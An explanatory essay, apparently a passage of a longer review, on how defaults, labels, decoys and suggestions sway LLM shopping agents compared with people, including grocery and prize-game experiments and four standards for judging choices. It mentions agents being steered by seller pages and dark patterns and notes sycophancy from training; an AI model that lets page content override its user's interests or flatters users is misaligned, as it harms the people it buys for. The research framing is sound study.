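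The phrase "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 percent to GPT-4o, which is a lot for a recommendation that doesn't name the experts. The effect depended on whether the recommendation fitted the product. On a coffee machine, the same words were worth only 1.9 percent, while a recommendation suited to coffee machines was worth 21.6 percent. So GPT-4o seems to have treated the recommendation as evidence, but to have given it more weight than an unsupported claim deserves.

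The clearest bias appeared when both products carried the same fact in different words. One description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the headphones, and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns them. GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22 percent for the first wording, which the evidence can't justify because both sentences give a shopper the same information. Llama 3.3 70B, however, showed no preference between the two wordings, and for GPT-4o Mini the difference was worth less than 2 percent.

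These premiums are rough estimates. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs of products in each category, and the premium for the best-selling claim ranged from 10 percent for one pair of headphones to over 26 percent for another. Rewording the instruction moved the larger premiums by up to about 8 percentage points. The difference between premiums of 2 and 20 percent is too large for this variation to explain, but the difference between 13 and 20 percent may not be.

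In another shopping experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), endorsements made agents more likely to buy a product and "sponsored" tags made them less likely to, so agents don't follow every label that stands out, either. We would expect the same from a shopper who treats labels as evidence, since a sponsored tag mainly shows that the seller paid for the position.

### When the user states a preference

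In the experiments described so far, the agent had to decide how much a label should count. Cherep and colleagues also tested six models with a one-sentence description of the user to guide that decision, for instance that the user is on a tight budget, values highly rated products or doesn't trust expert recommendations.

The sentence about distrust nearly removed the effect of the labels and occasionally reversed it, while prices and ratings still influenced the models' choices. When the user was instead described as highly valuing expert recommendations, the models followed the label almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and rating.

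This suggests that labels do not overpower agents, since the models could disregard a label when one short sentence gave them a reason to. In the main experiment they had no such reason, and an instruction to find "the best product" arguably gives an agent reason to consider expert opinion.

A stated preference overrode everything else in the models' choices, which worries the researchers. Their concern is fair, since a person on a tight budget may still pay a dollar more for a much better lamp, and a friend shopping for them would understand this. But the models were given only one fact about their user, so it's not surprising that they relied on it heavily. A fuller description might lead to more balanced choices.

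Such a sentence also protects only users who anticipate which labels the agent will see, and most people who ask for a desk lamp won't anticipate them.

### What the comparison with people can show

Cherep and colleagues summarize their results by averaging the effects of order, rating, price and label. The average is about 7 points for people, and for models it ranges from about 13 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to about 31 (Claude Sonnet 4). Every model's average is higher than people's, which is the basis for saying that agents are generally more easily swayed.

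The average mixes good reasons for choosing a product with poor ones, so a fairly sensible shopper and a useless one can get almost the same score. Llama 4 Maverick averages about 25 points, nearly all from a preference for cheaper and better-rated products, which most users would want an agent to have. GPT-4.1 Nano averages about 23 points, nearly all from its habit of buying the first product it sees.

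Even a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer can influence an agent through both its value and its wording. Most people can use a second packet of cookies but have little use for a second video projector, so an agent that weighed only the value of the deal should respond much more to the offer on food and deodorant than on durable goods. In the main experiment, the effect was 42 points for consumable products and 37 points for durable ones. The agents responded somewhat more to the offer on consumables, but the difference was small enough that the wording itself seems to have influenced them too.

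The paper also claims that agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people, and mentions responses of more than 90 points. But people took part only in the main version, and none of the responses above 90 points comes from that version. People might well have followed the labels more often too if the ratings and prices had given them no basis for choosing.

Dividing the label effect by the price effect gives a fairer comparison. This ratio was about 1.05 in people, 1.14 in Claude Sonnet 4, 0.55 in GPT-5 and 0.05 in Llama 4 Maverick. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to weigh labels against price much as people do, though it reacts more strongly to both. GPT-5 gives labels about half as much weight relative to price as people do.

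These ratios are rough, especially the human one. The price effect in people wasn't statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no price effect, in which case the ratio would have no upper limit. They are also compatible with a larger price effect and a ratio well below one. The human sample was only thirty people, and the standard errors the paper describes allow for similarities between trials with the same label or product category, but not between choices by the same person.

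A high ratio can also mean that a shopper hardly responds to price. GPT-4.1 Mini's ratio is 3.7, mostly because its price effect was small and not significant. Buecheler and colleagues saw an extreme case in Amazon's Nova Micro, which kept choosing headphones with a strong sales claim at more than twice the price. This may reflect indifference to price more than gullibility, since the model also picked the more expensive of two identical, unlabeled products 44 percent of the time when the prices differed by 10 percent.

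### Weight and noise

Agents may also shift further than people because there is less randomness in their choices. Suppose that two products are equally good and one of them has a label. Let w stand for how much the label counts in the product's favour, and t for the amount of noise in the choice. A standard model of choice gives the probability of picking the labelled product as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w / t))

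Two shoppers who give a label the same weight (w = 0.4) can differ widely in how often they pick the labelled product. A noisy shopper (t = 1) picks it 60 percent of the time, while a steady one (t = 0.1) picks it 98 percent of the time. Measured from an even split, the label shifts the noisy shopper's choices by 10 percentage points and the steady shopper's by 48, about five times as much.

The steady shopper is hypersensitive compared with the noisy one, but does not necessarily value labels more. If an experiment records only how often shoppers choose the labelled product, we can work out the ratio of w to t, but not either value alone.

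Noise here includes differences in taste within a group of thirty people, as well as carelessness. One person wants the smaller speaker and another the louder one, and a badge rarely changes either's mind, so its average effect is small. Repeated runs of one model are more like a single shopper who repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. Cherep and colleagues also set the randomness of the models' output to a low 0.1 where they could. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at 1, but that setting is not the same as t, because o4 Mini still chose by rating almost every time.

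This could explain a good part of the gap between people and agents, but probably not all of it. If agents differed from people only in being steadier, all their effects should be larger by roughly the same factor. Claude Sonnet 4's label effect was 3.8 times as large as people's and its price effect 3.5 times, which fits this explanation, but its rating effect was more than nine times as large. GPT-5's label effect was only 1.4 times as large as people's, while its rating effect was twelve times as large. These multiples shouldn't be taken literally, because the human figures are too uncertain, but they suggest that agents also weigh the cues differently and give far more weight to ratings than people do.

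One way to separate weight from noise is to repeat the same choice. If a person sees the same two kettles several times and keeps switching between them, t is large for that person. If each person chooses consistently but people disagree with one another, the spread comes from differences in taste. In ABxLab's human baseline, 30 people completed 1,500 trials that were all different, so there are no repeated choices to examine.

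The other way is to raise the price of the labelled product, as Buecheler and colleagues did with models. Let g be the extra price in percent and b how much each percent counts against the product. The probability of picking it becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − b × g) / t))

This is one half when g equals w / b, whatever the noise. If w is 0.4 and b is 0.1, both the noisy shopper and the steady one are indifferent at a premium of 4 percent. The steady one switches abruptly around that premium, while the noisy one shifts gradually to the cheaper product as the premium rises. The premium at which a shopper is indifferent therefore measures how much the label counts relative to price, and the steepness of the switch measures how steady the shopper is.

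Buecheler and colleagues had no human participants. Running a version of their test with people would be a better way to find out whether agents overvalue labels than running another thousand trials with agents at equal prices.

The distinction matters less to sellers. A badge that wins 98 percent of sales between two similar products is worth more to them than one that wins 60 percent, even if both groups of buyers give it the same weight.

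### Decoys

Unlike the labels, a decoy shifts choices without claiming anything about the product. Suppose a shop sells headphones with a 20-hour battery for $60 and better ones with a 30-hour battery for $80. It then adds a decoy, a third pair with a 28-hour battery for $85. Nobody should buy the third pair, since the $80 pair is cheaper and its battery lasts longer. But the decoy makes the $80 pair look good by comparison, and some shoppers who would have bought the $60 pair now choose the $80 one. The decoy counts as a nudge because it leaves the two original options and their prices unchanged.

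*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard decoy test, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982 and researchers have since applied to language models. One group chooses between two comparable options. Another group chooses from the same two plus a decoy that is worse than one of them in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. Researchers measure how much the choice between the original two changes. A consistent shopper's preference should hardly change, because the decoy gives almost no information about either of them.

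Kevin Bösch's 2025 working paper, *Biased Decisions of Large Language Models*, examined agents that operate a computer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), which Bösch co-wrote, reports that he found the decoy effect in these agents too. This matters because most earlier work on decoys had models answer a question in text, whereas these agents have to navigate a screen and click on their choice. The 2026 paper itself tested defaults and social labels in an online grocery shop.

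The effect also occurs outside shopping. Liu and He (2024) compared the influence of decoys on models with people's judgements of how credible medical information is in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*. They also concluded that models are at risk of this bias.

The 2026 evidence adds little. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), published in a student journal, reports a significant decoy effect in GPT-4o Mini, along with four other biases. The experiment set the randomness of the model's output to zero. At that setting a model gives its most likely answer practically every time, so a slight preference for the $80 headphones that the decoy favors would produce the same result as a strong one. The study can therefore show that a decoy changes the model's choice, but not how much it changes the model's preference. An experimenter could measure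 that by raising the price of the $80 pair until the decoy no longer leads the model to choose it.

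## Whether more reasoning or newer models reduce the effect

Many current models have a reasoning setting, which lets customers set how much step-by-step working the model may produce before it acts. We might expect nudges to have less effect on a model that reasons for longer, since it has more opportunity to compare the products and less need to rely on whatever stands out on the page.

According to dual-process theory in psychology, fast, automatic thinking leads to some errors that slow, deliberate thinking can correct. This is a reason to expect more reasoning to reduce the effect of nudges. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People often answer that the ball costs 10 cents, and it takes some effort to see that it costs 5. GPT-3, an early language model, often made the same mistake.

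The theory predicts that the effect of deliberation depends on the nudge. More thought should weaken a default, because defaults work on people who aren't paying much attention. But it could strengthen a label about other customers, which works only if someone reads it and takes it into account. Halimeh and colleagues tested both predictions on agents in the online grocery shop mentioned earlier.

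### The grocery experiment

*Who can be nudged?* (Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, 2021) had tested people in a shop of the same design. Participants imagined that friends were coming to dinner and that they still needed tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The shop offered two products in each category, which a pretest had found about equally attractive. It preselected one product in each pair for some participants, labeled one as having the highest customer recommendation rate in its category for others, and applied both nudges to the same product for a third group. Both nudges worked in two experiments with 1,561 participants in total.

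Halimeh and colleagues translated the materials into English and ran 3,600 agents through the shop, using six models from three companies. The prompt described the dinner and told the agent to learn about the products, choose the one it preferred in each category and follow the website's instructions carefully. Each agent used a web browser to buy six products, for 21,600 choices in all. A third of the agents saw no nudge, a third found one product of each pair preselected, and a third saw a label for the highest customer satisfaction rate. Half of each group had reasoning switched off, and the other half had it set to high.

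In each group, the nudge favored one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest. If the nudge had no effect, agents would therefore be expected to choose the nudged products 50 percent of the time, even if the model always preferred the same tomatoes. The rate for agents that saw no nudge was very close to this.

With reasoning off, agents kept the preselected product 92 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent at high reasoning. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96 percent of the time with reasoning off and 98 percent at high reasoning. These are estimates for a typical run, and the raw shares may be a few points closer to 50 percent.

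Both differences are in the predicted directions and unlikely to be due to chance. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects the influence of nudges instead of reducing it. They report that high reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default and raised the odds of following the label by about 70 percent. Odds can make small changes near 100 percent sound large. If p is the probability of a choice, its odds are

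odds = p / (1 − p)

so a fall from 92 to 86 percent takes the odds from about 11.5 to about 6. The 70 percent rise for the label corresponds to less than two percentage points. That is a small change to support a claim about redirection, though there was hardly any room for a larger one.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows how often each model chose the nudged product. The label figures for the two Gemini models are calculated from the coefficients that Halimeh and colleagues published.

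| Model | Default, reasoning off | Default, reasoning high | Label, reasoning off | Label, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

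Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for almost two thirds of the total fall in default-keeping across the six models. At high reasoning, it ended up with the preselected product about as often as by chance. GPT-5.4 also kept defaults noticeably less often, but the rate changed by 5 points or less in the other four models. The label effect rose substantially only in GPT-5.4 Mini, and it fell slightly in GPT-5.4.

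### Two problems with the Claude results

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time at both settings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly every default. As in the prize game, rates this close to 100 percent don't show differences in how strong a nudge is. Reasoning could have considerably weakened the default's effect on Haiku without changing what Haiku bought.

Switching reasoning off also may not have stopped the Claude models from reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues checked the switch by asking all six models to count letters, such as the w's in the made-up word "waspbewwy". Across the models, accuracy rose from 80 percent with reasoning off to 99 percent at high reasoning. But both Claude models answered every question correctly even with reasoning off, because they usually spelled out the word in their answer. The GPT models hardly ever did so. The small differences in the Claude results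 therefore don't show that reasoning is irrelevant to how those models respond to nudges.

Gains in letter counting poorly predict changes in shopping choices. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini gained 63 points on the counting questions but kept defaults almost as often as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash was already 99 percent accurate at counting with reasoning off, yet turning reasoning on changed its shopping choices more than any other model's.

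Halimeh and colleagues also compared each company's larger model with its smaller one. Defaults affected the smaller models more, while the label affected the larger ones more. They had not predicted this pattern and treat it as tentative. It's hard to attribute the difference to size with only three pairs of models, two of which also differ in version number.

### Agents and people in the same shop

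Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment. Ingendahl and colleagues had planned their sample size using an estimate from earlier studies, which corresponds to people choosing the nudged product about 59 percent of the time. The agents chose it 86 to 98 percent of the time, which suggests a large gap unless people's actual rate was much higher than that estimate. But people have their own tastes in bread and coffee, and participants in the first experiment bought imaginary groceries for a flat payment of half a euro, so they had little reason to study the labels.

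The original experiment also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with less of it were more likely to keep the default, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent. In *Social Pressure on Heavy Thinkers?*, Schär (2021) found a clearer difference among people looking for further education courses. Those with a higher need for cognition were 29.1 percent less likely to choose the option that a social nudge favored.

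More reflective people followed the social nudge less in Schär's study, while agents with more reasoning followed the grocery label slightly more. These results are only loosely comparable because need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, is a lasting trait, and people who have more of it may also know more about marketing. A reasoning setting changes how much a model reasons on one task but doesn't give it any new experience of shops.

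### A satisfaction label may be good evidence

Halimeh and colleagues treat the label as social influence and count every choice that follows it as susceptibility. But the label was about customer satisfaction, not just about what other people bought, and that is close to what someone cooking for friends would want to know. Since the user had stated no preference and people found the two products about equally attractive, a friend doing the shopping might well pick the tomatoes with the higher satisfaction rate, and few hosts would object.

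If the label is evidence of quality, high reasoning may have improved the agents' choices. A preselected box is weaker evidence about the tomatoes than a satisfaction rate, even if some shoppers take it as a recommendation. At high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly ignored the box but still followed the label 98 percent of the time, as we would expect from a model that had become better at telling strong reasons from weak ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's rise from 91 to 99 percent could likewise mean that it read the pages more carefully.

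The label was still weak evidence, because it didn't give the size of the difference in satisfaction and a shop has an interest in promoting some products over others. The experimenters also put the label on each product in turn, as they had in the test shop.

The experiment can't show whether the agents were sensible or gullible, because they had little reason to reject the labeled product. A better test would have the user ask for organic milk and put the label on a carton that isn't organic. An agent that bought the labeled carton would be giving the label too much weight, because it is sensible to use the label only to choose between products that both meet the request.

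### Reasoning effort in the prize game

The game with hidden prizes avoids some of this ambiguity, because the researchers know what each basket is worth. In their 2026 paper, Cherep and colleagues reran the game with three of the stronger models at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 played at minimal, low and medium effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet played at low and medium. The levels aren't comparable between companies. Low effort allowed Gemini 128 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while the minimum possible for Claude was 1,024.

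At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 took the default basket 99 percent of the time, as often as some much older models. The rate fell as effort increased, and at medium effort all three models took the default less often than people, who took it 88 percent of the time.

More reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to follow early suggestions. It followed them 64 percent of the time at minimal effort and 60 percent at low effort, compared with 35 percent for people. At medium effort, its rate was no longer significantly higher than the human rate. GPT-5 followed late suggestions less often than people did at minimal and low effort, only 13 percent of the time, and more reasoning brought this rate closer to the human one too.

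More reasoning helped less consistently when the game reduced the fee for looking at one prize. When the discount was on a prize other than the most valuable one, GPT-5 was less likely to look at that prize first as its reasoning effort increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to. The discount may have been worth taking in some of these rounds, so Gemini's increase isn't necessarily a mistake. But longer reasoning clearly does harm in some other tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tests in which it made models less accurate, including simple counting questions with distracting details and prediction problems with misleading features.

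Cherep and colleagues summarize these results fairly in the longer abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, where they write that reasoning can bring models closer to human sensitivity in some configurations, but does so inconsistently and at substantial cost.

### What the extra reasoning costs

Cherep and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. These figures apply only to GPT-5 in rounds with the default nudge, but Dolan presents the same range as the general cost of running robust agents.

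Minimal effort also costs very little to begin with. GPT-5 used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step even at low effort, and a default round takes between 1 and 12 steps. A model that accepts the default can finish immediately, while one that declines has to search for a basket, so part of the additional cost may come from playing the rest of the round rather than from deciding whether to accept the offer. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when a default was present as when it wasn't, perhaps because it used tokens to evaluate the offer.

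Cherep and colleagues estimate that the additional reasoning costs hundreds or thousands of dollars a month for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. At 3,000 decisions a day, $1,000 a month is about one cent per decision. Someone buying a desk lamp would hardly notice that, but a company running many cheap agents might well choose a lower reasoning setting.

The benefit of more reasoning depends on the nudge. In the default rounds, nearly every model earned between 175 and 179 points, including models that accepted every offer, so declining the default could add little to a model's score. Careful play could gain more in the rounds with random suggestions. Most models earned between 137 and 166 points in those rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 matched people, who earned 171 to 174. The models ran at their providers' standard reasoning settings, and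 these four differ from the rest in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

### Newer models

It is hard to tell whether newer models respond less to nudges, because GPT-5's response to defaults varied with its reasoning effort. At minimal effort it behaved much like GPT-4o, while at medium effort it accepted defaults less often than people did. A difference between an old model and a new one may therefore mostly reflect how much reasoning each was allowed. GPT-5 Mini, from the same generation, accepted the default 99 percent of the time at its standard setting.

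The shopping experiments also suggest that how much newer models improve depends on the situation. Labels affected GPT-5 less than half as much as GPT-4o when products differed in price and rating, but only slightly less when they didn't. But dark patterns work more often on larger models and reasoning models.

The six models in the grocery shop are the newest in the experiments described so far, and defaults and labels strongly affected all of them when reasoning was off. Halimeh and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so these six may now behave differently. We also can't infer from these results how later models will respond.

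### Why nudges affect agents so strongly

One possible cause is that models learn from text that contains a great deal about what people choose and why. A model that had picked up human habits from this text should shift its choices in the same direction as people and by about the same amount. Most models shift in the same direction, but by a different amount.

The explanation fits the results better if models tend to give the most common answer. In the prize game, most people took the default, so a model that always made the most common choice would take it every time. This could also explain why o3 Mini followed early suggestions more often than people did and late ones less often. There were six baskets, and 35 percent of people chose the one suggested early, which probably made it the most popular choice. Only 25 percent chose the one suggested late, and most of the others probably kept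 the basket they had already picked. But the idea doesn't fit the many models that followed late suggestions more often than people did. It also doesn't account for what players learn by opening cells.

Developers also train models to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which can make models sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user's opinions. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the same training may make agents responsive to social labels, although their experiment didn't test this. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 didn't simply treat every recommendation on a page as an instruction, since it followed early suggestions far more often than late ones.

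A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. Models may follow the user first and rely on the page for guidance when the user has said nothing relevant. This would explain why one sentence about distrusting experts nearly removed the effect of labels in the test shop. In the grocery shop, the prompt told agents to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have encouraged them to accept what the site had selected. The agents that saw no nudge had the same prompt, so the 50 percent baseline is sound, but the effects might shrink without that line. Researchers could test the role of training by running the same model before and after instruction training. Halimeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training amplified biases in written answers, but neither they nor Cherep and colleagues compared nudged agents this way.

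A less worrying explanation is that agents use labels mainly to break ties. If so, labels should have the most influence when the products are similar and lose it when the user says what matters to them. Both happened in the test shop. In the grocery shop, people found the products in each pair about equally attractive, so tie-breaking could account for much of the agents' behavior there too.

Tie-breaking can't explain every case. GPT-4o chose a much more expensive pair of headphones just because of how the description worded the return rate, although the price difference was a clear reason to choose the other pair. In the prize game, GPT models also often switched to late suggestions that were worse than their first choice.

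Finally, a model may recognize an experiment and reproduce the result it associates with it, since its training text probably includes descriptions of famous studies. If so, the effect should be stronger in the textbook version than in versions where researchers change the content. But the prize game and the German grocery study are not famous, although demonstrations of the game are online. A model that reproduced their results should also have matched people's choices instead of going so far beyond them. Recognition is a more serious concern for the decoy effect, which researchers have studied for decades.

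The letter-counting questions show how much familiarity can matter. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 correctly counted the r's in "raspberry" in 95 of 100 tries, probably because the question resembles a well-known one about "strawberry". It correctly counted the w's in "waspbewwy" in none of 100 tries. At high reasoning, it got both right every time. Researchers could test nudges similarly, by comparing a textbook decoy problem with one about invented products and by telling the model in some runs which experiment it is in. If the decoy worked only in the textbook version or when the model was told which experiment it was in, we would learn little from it about how an agent shops for headphones.

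## Four standards for calling a choice suboptimal

Whether an agent that takes the default every time is making a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Research on nudges uses at least four standards, often without naming them: perfect rationality, resource rationality, the human baseline and fidelity to the user.

### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much the chooser values an outcome, and expected utility averages over everything that might happen. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o, and U(a, o) is the value of option a when o happens, then

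EU(a) = Σ p(o) × U(a, o)

If a kettle has a 90 percent chance of being worth $50 to its buyer and a 10 percent chance of being worth nothing, its expected utility is $45 before subtracting the price.

The formula has no term for presentation, so a badge can change a rational choice only if it carries information that changes the probabilities. Researchers can test for this by offering the same options with and without the cue. If the cue is uninformative and one option is better than the rest, the choice should stay the same.

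Thaler and Sunstein call perfectly rational choosers "Econs" and say that Econs would ignore nudges, as *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) points out. Taken literally, this means that many of the nudges in the experiments on agents would not count as nudges, since even an Econ would pay attention to a Wirecutter recommendation that might be true.

The loss from a choice is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the chosen option. When the best options tie, choosing any of them loses nothing, so a perfectly rational chooser may let a label decide. But a label that shifts choices toward a leaky kettle by even 5 percentage points may cause a substantial loss.

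The main weakness of this standard is that it doesn't count the effort of deciding. A shopper who spent a weekend comparing every kettle on sale would meet it. To apply it, researchers also need to know what each option is worth to the chooser, which they rarely do outside games with points.

### What a default can reveal

Keeping a default can be rational if it reveals what the person who set it thinks is best. *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* (McKenzie, Leong and Sher, 2020) describes experiments by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006). Participants playing policymakers were more likely to make organ donation the default if they were willing to donate themselves. Other participants inferred from a donation default that the policymakers were willing to donate and thought people ought to be donors. Someone who knows little about pensions likewise has some reason to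 stay in the plan their employer picked.

The strength of that reason depends on who set the default. Suppose an employee has no idea which of two pension plans is better, and the employer makes the better one the default with probability r. The employee should then believe with probability r that the default is the better plan. If r is one half, the default provides no information about which plan is better.

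In a 2013 experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, people repeatedly set defaults for one another. The setters picked the best default 98 percent of the time when their interests fully matched those of the people choosing, and 56 percent of the time when their interests conflicted. If r is 0.98, the employee would be foolish to ignore the default, but if r is 0.56, the default is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

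The setter also has to understand how defaults work. Zlatev, Daniels, Kim and Neale concluded in 2017, after 11 studies with more than 2,800 participants, that people trying to influence someone often set defaults no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to confusing materials and reran one of the studies, in which participants tried to steer a new employee toward one of two jobs. In the original version, 39 percent picked the default that suited their goal, compared with 62 percent in a simplified version. The figure was 88 percent in an easier task, where participants chose how to word a text message to a friend about where to meet for lunch. So people can usually set a default on purpose, but at 62 percent, the default is still a fairly weak signal of what the setter wants.

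This defence of following a cue fails when the chooser knows that the cue is random. If someone rolls a die to pick the pension default, r is one half and the employee learns nothing from it. Suggestions in the prize game were random too, but the instructions said only that the game would sometimes highlight a basket and show how many prizes of one type it held. In the first few rounds, a player could reasonably suspect that the highlighted basket was a good one. Over 20 rounds with suggestions, an attentive player might have worked out that they were random, and would then have had only the free cell as a reason to take one.

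It also fails when the cue gives the chooser no new information, as when GPT-4o preferred one wording of a return rate to another wording of the same rate.

A reasonable inference can still benefit someone else at the chooser's expense. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, since many of the rules of thumb that nudges trigger are good ones and people can drop them when they see a better way. But a designer who knows this can use people's reasoning to lead them to the option that suits the designer. For example, a shop whose defaults have been sensible can profit from a bad one because its customers have learned to trust them.

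### Resource rationality

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected that real choosers lack the knowledge and computing power that expected utility theory assumes. His alternative, bounded rationality, describes choosers who work within those limits, for instance by taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the idea a stricter form, resource rationality, whose formula is

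value of a way of deciding = expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of deciding

This standard applies to the method of choosing as well as the choice. A shopper who buys the first decent kettle they find may have decided well, even if it is the second-best.

Callaway and colleagues designed nudges with a program that applies this formula to a simulated player. Finding the best sequence of steps takes a lot of computing, so the program approximates it by evaluating each step as if the player had to choose immediately afterwards.

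The shortcut is simple enough to apply by hand to the first cell in the prize game. If the cell shows more than five prizes, the player takes that basket, and otherwise takes another. If the counts vary about as much as the number of heads in ten coin tosses, this improves the choice by about 0.6 prizes on average. When a prize is worth 23 points, the gain is about 14 points for a 2-point fee, so the player should open the cell. When a prize is worth 3 points, the gain is less than the fee, so the player should leave the cell closed.

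This calculation leaves out the player's time. At 30 points to the cent, a second is worth about 8 points to someone who values their time at $10 an hour. If a click takes two seconds, it uses about 17 points' worth of time, which is more than even the 23-point prize justifies. Such a player should pick blindly or take whatever the game offers.

The standard's main weakness is that researchers can excuse almost any lazy choice by assuming a high enough cost. For agents, the provider's price is a reasonable measure of that cost, but it's still unclear which limits to treat as fixed. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* describes a closely related idea, bounded optimality, under which an agent is optimal if it earns as much reward per unit of time as its computational architecture allows. It also points out that an agent can sometimes loosen its limits by learning.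 A model's reasoning setting raises a similar problem because the customer chooses it. Accepting nearly every default may be the best GPT-5 can do at minimal effort, in which case the bad decision may be the customer's choice of that setting.

### The human baseline

The human baseline requires only that a cue should sway an agent no more than it sways people. Researchers measure

shift = P(choice with the cue) − P(choice without the cue)

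for both, and the agent fails if its shift is larger. The models that always took the default in the prize game shifted more than people did, so they fail.

Researchers can apply this test without knowing which option is best or how much effort deciding takes. If two lamps in a shop differ in ten ways and the user hasn't stated a preference, it may be the only test they can apply. A company replacing its human buyers with agents can also use it to find out whether suppliers' web pages will influence its purchases more than before.

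Judging agents by whether they match people has a weakness, which is that people may be wrong. An agent would pass if a countdown clock rushed it into bad bookings as often as it rushed people, and would fail if it gave proper weight to a useful safety label that people pay too little attention to. Cherep and colleagues write that strong reasoning models can achieve "human-level behavioral robustness", but they stress that models at this level are still sensitive to nudges.

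A limit on how much cues may sway an agent also does not catch agents that respond too little. For example, o3 Mini passes in the late-suggestion rounds, although it probably ignored many good baskets. Researchers could require agents to respond neither more nor less than people do, but then an agent would fail for sensibly ignoring a worthless cue that sways people.

### Fidelity to the user

An agent is faithful if it chooses what the user asked for or would endorse. One test is to show the user what the agent chose, what it passed over and why, and ask whether they would have wanted something else. In the formula for expected utility, U is now the user's utility, which the agent has to estimate from a short request and whatever else it knows.

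By this standard, an agent's response to a best-seller badge can be right for one user and wrong for another. Someone who wants a decent lamp by tomorrow and trusts other buyers may be happy with the best seller, but someone who thinks best-seller lists are mostly marketing won't be.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, show why it can be hard to check whether an agent is faithful to its user. One shopping agent recommends highly rated products whether or not they suit the user. Another works out what the user values and recommends accordingly. Both users buy what their agent recommends, and neither can look through everything on sale, so the purchases don't show which agent was faithful. The researchers suggest changing the products' ratings to see whether the recommendations change. A change wouldn't by itself show that an agent is unfaithful, since a faithful agent should also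 respond to ratings if its user cares about them.

This standard has a weakness, because a user's request can differ from what the user would endorse. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest flight, and the agent books one that costs $5 more but avoids a night in an airport. The agent disobeyed, but most travellers would approve. Yet if an agent may depart from a request whenever it expects approval, it can justify a great many purchases. The user's approval also isn't an independent check if the user sees the same page, because a badge that swayed the agent may persuade the user that the agent chose well.

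### Points earned in the default rounds

The prize game avoids this difficulty by scoring choices in points. In the 2025 preprint, Cherep and colleagues report that random play earns 150 points and optimal play 183.64. A player's share of the possible gain is therefore

share = (points earned − 150) / (183.64 − 150)

The table gives the average points for people and for the four models that took the default basket every time, along with the shares calculated from those points. A negative share means the player did worse than picking blindly.

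| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default | Share without | Share with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160.91 | 174.92 | 32% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 162.70 | 179.54 | 38% | 88% |
| o3 Mini | 158.89 | 179.54 | 26% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.26 | 179.54 | −5% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 142.95 | 179.54 | −21% | 88% |

It isn't clear what "optimal" means here. In the 2026 paper, Cherep and colleagues call 183.64 the resource-rational optimum, which would mean it already allows for fees. Neither version explains the calculation in its main text. A single number can't be exactly right for every round, because some boards have two baskets and others five or six, and a player gains more by choosing among more baskets. The 183.64 may instead be the average value of the best basket, which a player could earn only by seeing every cell for free. A rough calculation supports this. If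 the counts vary like coin tosses or a little more, and the prize values are spread evenly, such a player would average around 180 points on the boards in the default experiment.

The shares are therefore approximate. If the true maximum were 181, people would have earned 80 percent of the possible gain and the four models 95 percent. The models would still be ahead, but the difference is not statistically significant, so it's safer to conclude that they did about as well as people than that they did better.

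The four models earned the same amount to the hundredth of a point because they took the same default baskets and paid no fees. Their score is the average value of those baskets. Since the prize values always add up to 30, the baskets must have held about six of each prize instead of the usual five. The default is worth just as much on average when the prizes have very unequal values, but searching becomes more worthwhile. Even then, the default is hard to beat. On a board with five baskets and two prizes, a player who ignored it and searched the row for the more valuable prize would come out ahead only if that prize was worth about 25 of the 30 points or more, again by a rough calculation.

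So the same behavior fails the human baseline but does fairly well on resource rationality. It fails the standard of perfect rationality whenever the player's information favored another basket, though that may not have happened often.

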